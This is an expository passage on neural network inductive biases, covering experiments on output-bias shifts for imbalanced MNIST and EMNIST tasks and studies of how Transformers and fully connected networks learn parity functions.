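In 2019, Mingard and colleagues tested their expectation that entropy bias matters most when classes are unequal in size. Before training, they added a constant to the threshold term of a network's output unit. A positive constant makes a random network label more inputs 1, and a negative constant makes it label fewer inputs 1. They then trained the shifted networks on two tasks with unequal classes. One task was to separate one MNIST digit, labeled 0, from the other nine, labeled 1. The other was to separate one class of EMNIST, a collection of handwritten letters and digits, from the other 46.

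Shifts that made random networks output more ones led to higher test accuracy after training, even though every network fit all its training examples. The researchers suggest that the shift brought the prior closer to the true class balance. For a fully connected network on MNIST, accuracy peaked near the shift that matched the true balance. The other combinations of network and data set showed no such clear peak.

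Always answering 1 scores about 90 percent on the MNIST task and 98 percent on the EMNIST task, so high overall accuracy doesn't show that a network can recognize the rare class. The researchers therefore also measured how well the networks recognized that class when allowed to mislabel only 1 percent of the common class. The results were less consistent. In two of the experiments, recognition of the rare class rose and fell with accuracy, but in the others the relationship was unclear.

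These results fit the prediction that a preference for lopsided functions helps a network match the base rate but is not enough to find the rare cases. Mingard and colleagues call the results preliminary. They averaged over only ten training runs per setting, with 100 training images for MNIST and 500 for EMNIST. The shift also changes where gradient descent starts, so part of the effect may come from training rather than from the prior.

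### Parity

A preference for structured functions does not necessarily extend to every function with a short description. Parity is balanced and easy to describe, yet the scale-1 network did worse than chance on the parity of five bits, probably because random networks tend to give similar inputs the same label. An input's nearest neighbors all have the opposite parity, so a network that copies their labels is always wrong.

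Gradient descent may add to the difficulty. *Learning to Reason with Neural Networks* (2022) found that certain networks trained by gradient descent on Boolean functions tend to learn products of a few bits before products of more bits. This order helps with functions that a network can build up in stages. But the parity of many bits is a single product of all of them, so learning products of fewer bits brings a network no closer to it.

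In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) studied how much data and training a network needs to learn parity. The label was the parity of half of the input bits, and the network had to discover which half. Paren trained a small Transformer and a fully connected network with three layers of weights. From 8,000 examples, both learned the task perfectly for 16-bit inputs, of which there are 65,536. An entropy-only learner that memorized the training examples would have scored about 56 percent on the test, because roughly one test input in nine also appeared in the training set. With 80,000 examples, the fully connected network reliably learned the 22-bit version after seeing no more than 2 percent of the possible inputs.

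Networks can therefore learn parity, but they need far more data than its short description suggests. There are only 12,870 ways to choose 8 of 16 input bits, so 14 bits of information identify the target. A learner restricted to these parities would need only a few more than 14 labels, while the networks received thousands.

The networks' preference for other patterns was even clearer when several were available at once. Paren built data sets with one parity that always predicted the label and five parities over fewer bits that each predicted it 60 percent of the time. With 8,000 examples, both networks fit the training data almost perfectly, but they generally struggled to use the reliable parity once it involved 10 or more input bits. They had learned a 16-bit parity from the same number of examples when it was the only pattern available. When the unreliable parities used only two bits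 each, the networks could use a somewhat larger reliable parity and failed only at 14 bits.

When Paren made the parity disagree with the label in some examples, the Transformer lost less accuracy than the fully connected network, which often memorized the wrong labels. But the Transformer had more trouble with parities of many bits. The Transformer had about 35 times as many weights and a different training setup, so these differences don't come from the design alone.

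A failure to learn parity isn't always evidence about the prior. With 80,000 examples of the 18-bit task, the Transformer was still at chance after 10,000 training steps, even on the examples it had trained on. After 100,000 steps, it reached 100 percent accuracy on both training and test data. The failure at 10,000 steps reflects slow optimization, since the network hadn't yet found any function that fit. By contrast, with 2,400 examples and 10,000 steps, it found a function that fit 99 percent of the training labels, but that function wasn't parity, since it got only 54 percent of the test labels right.
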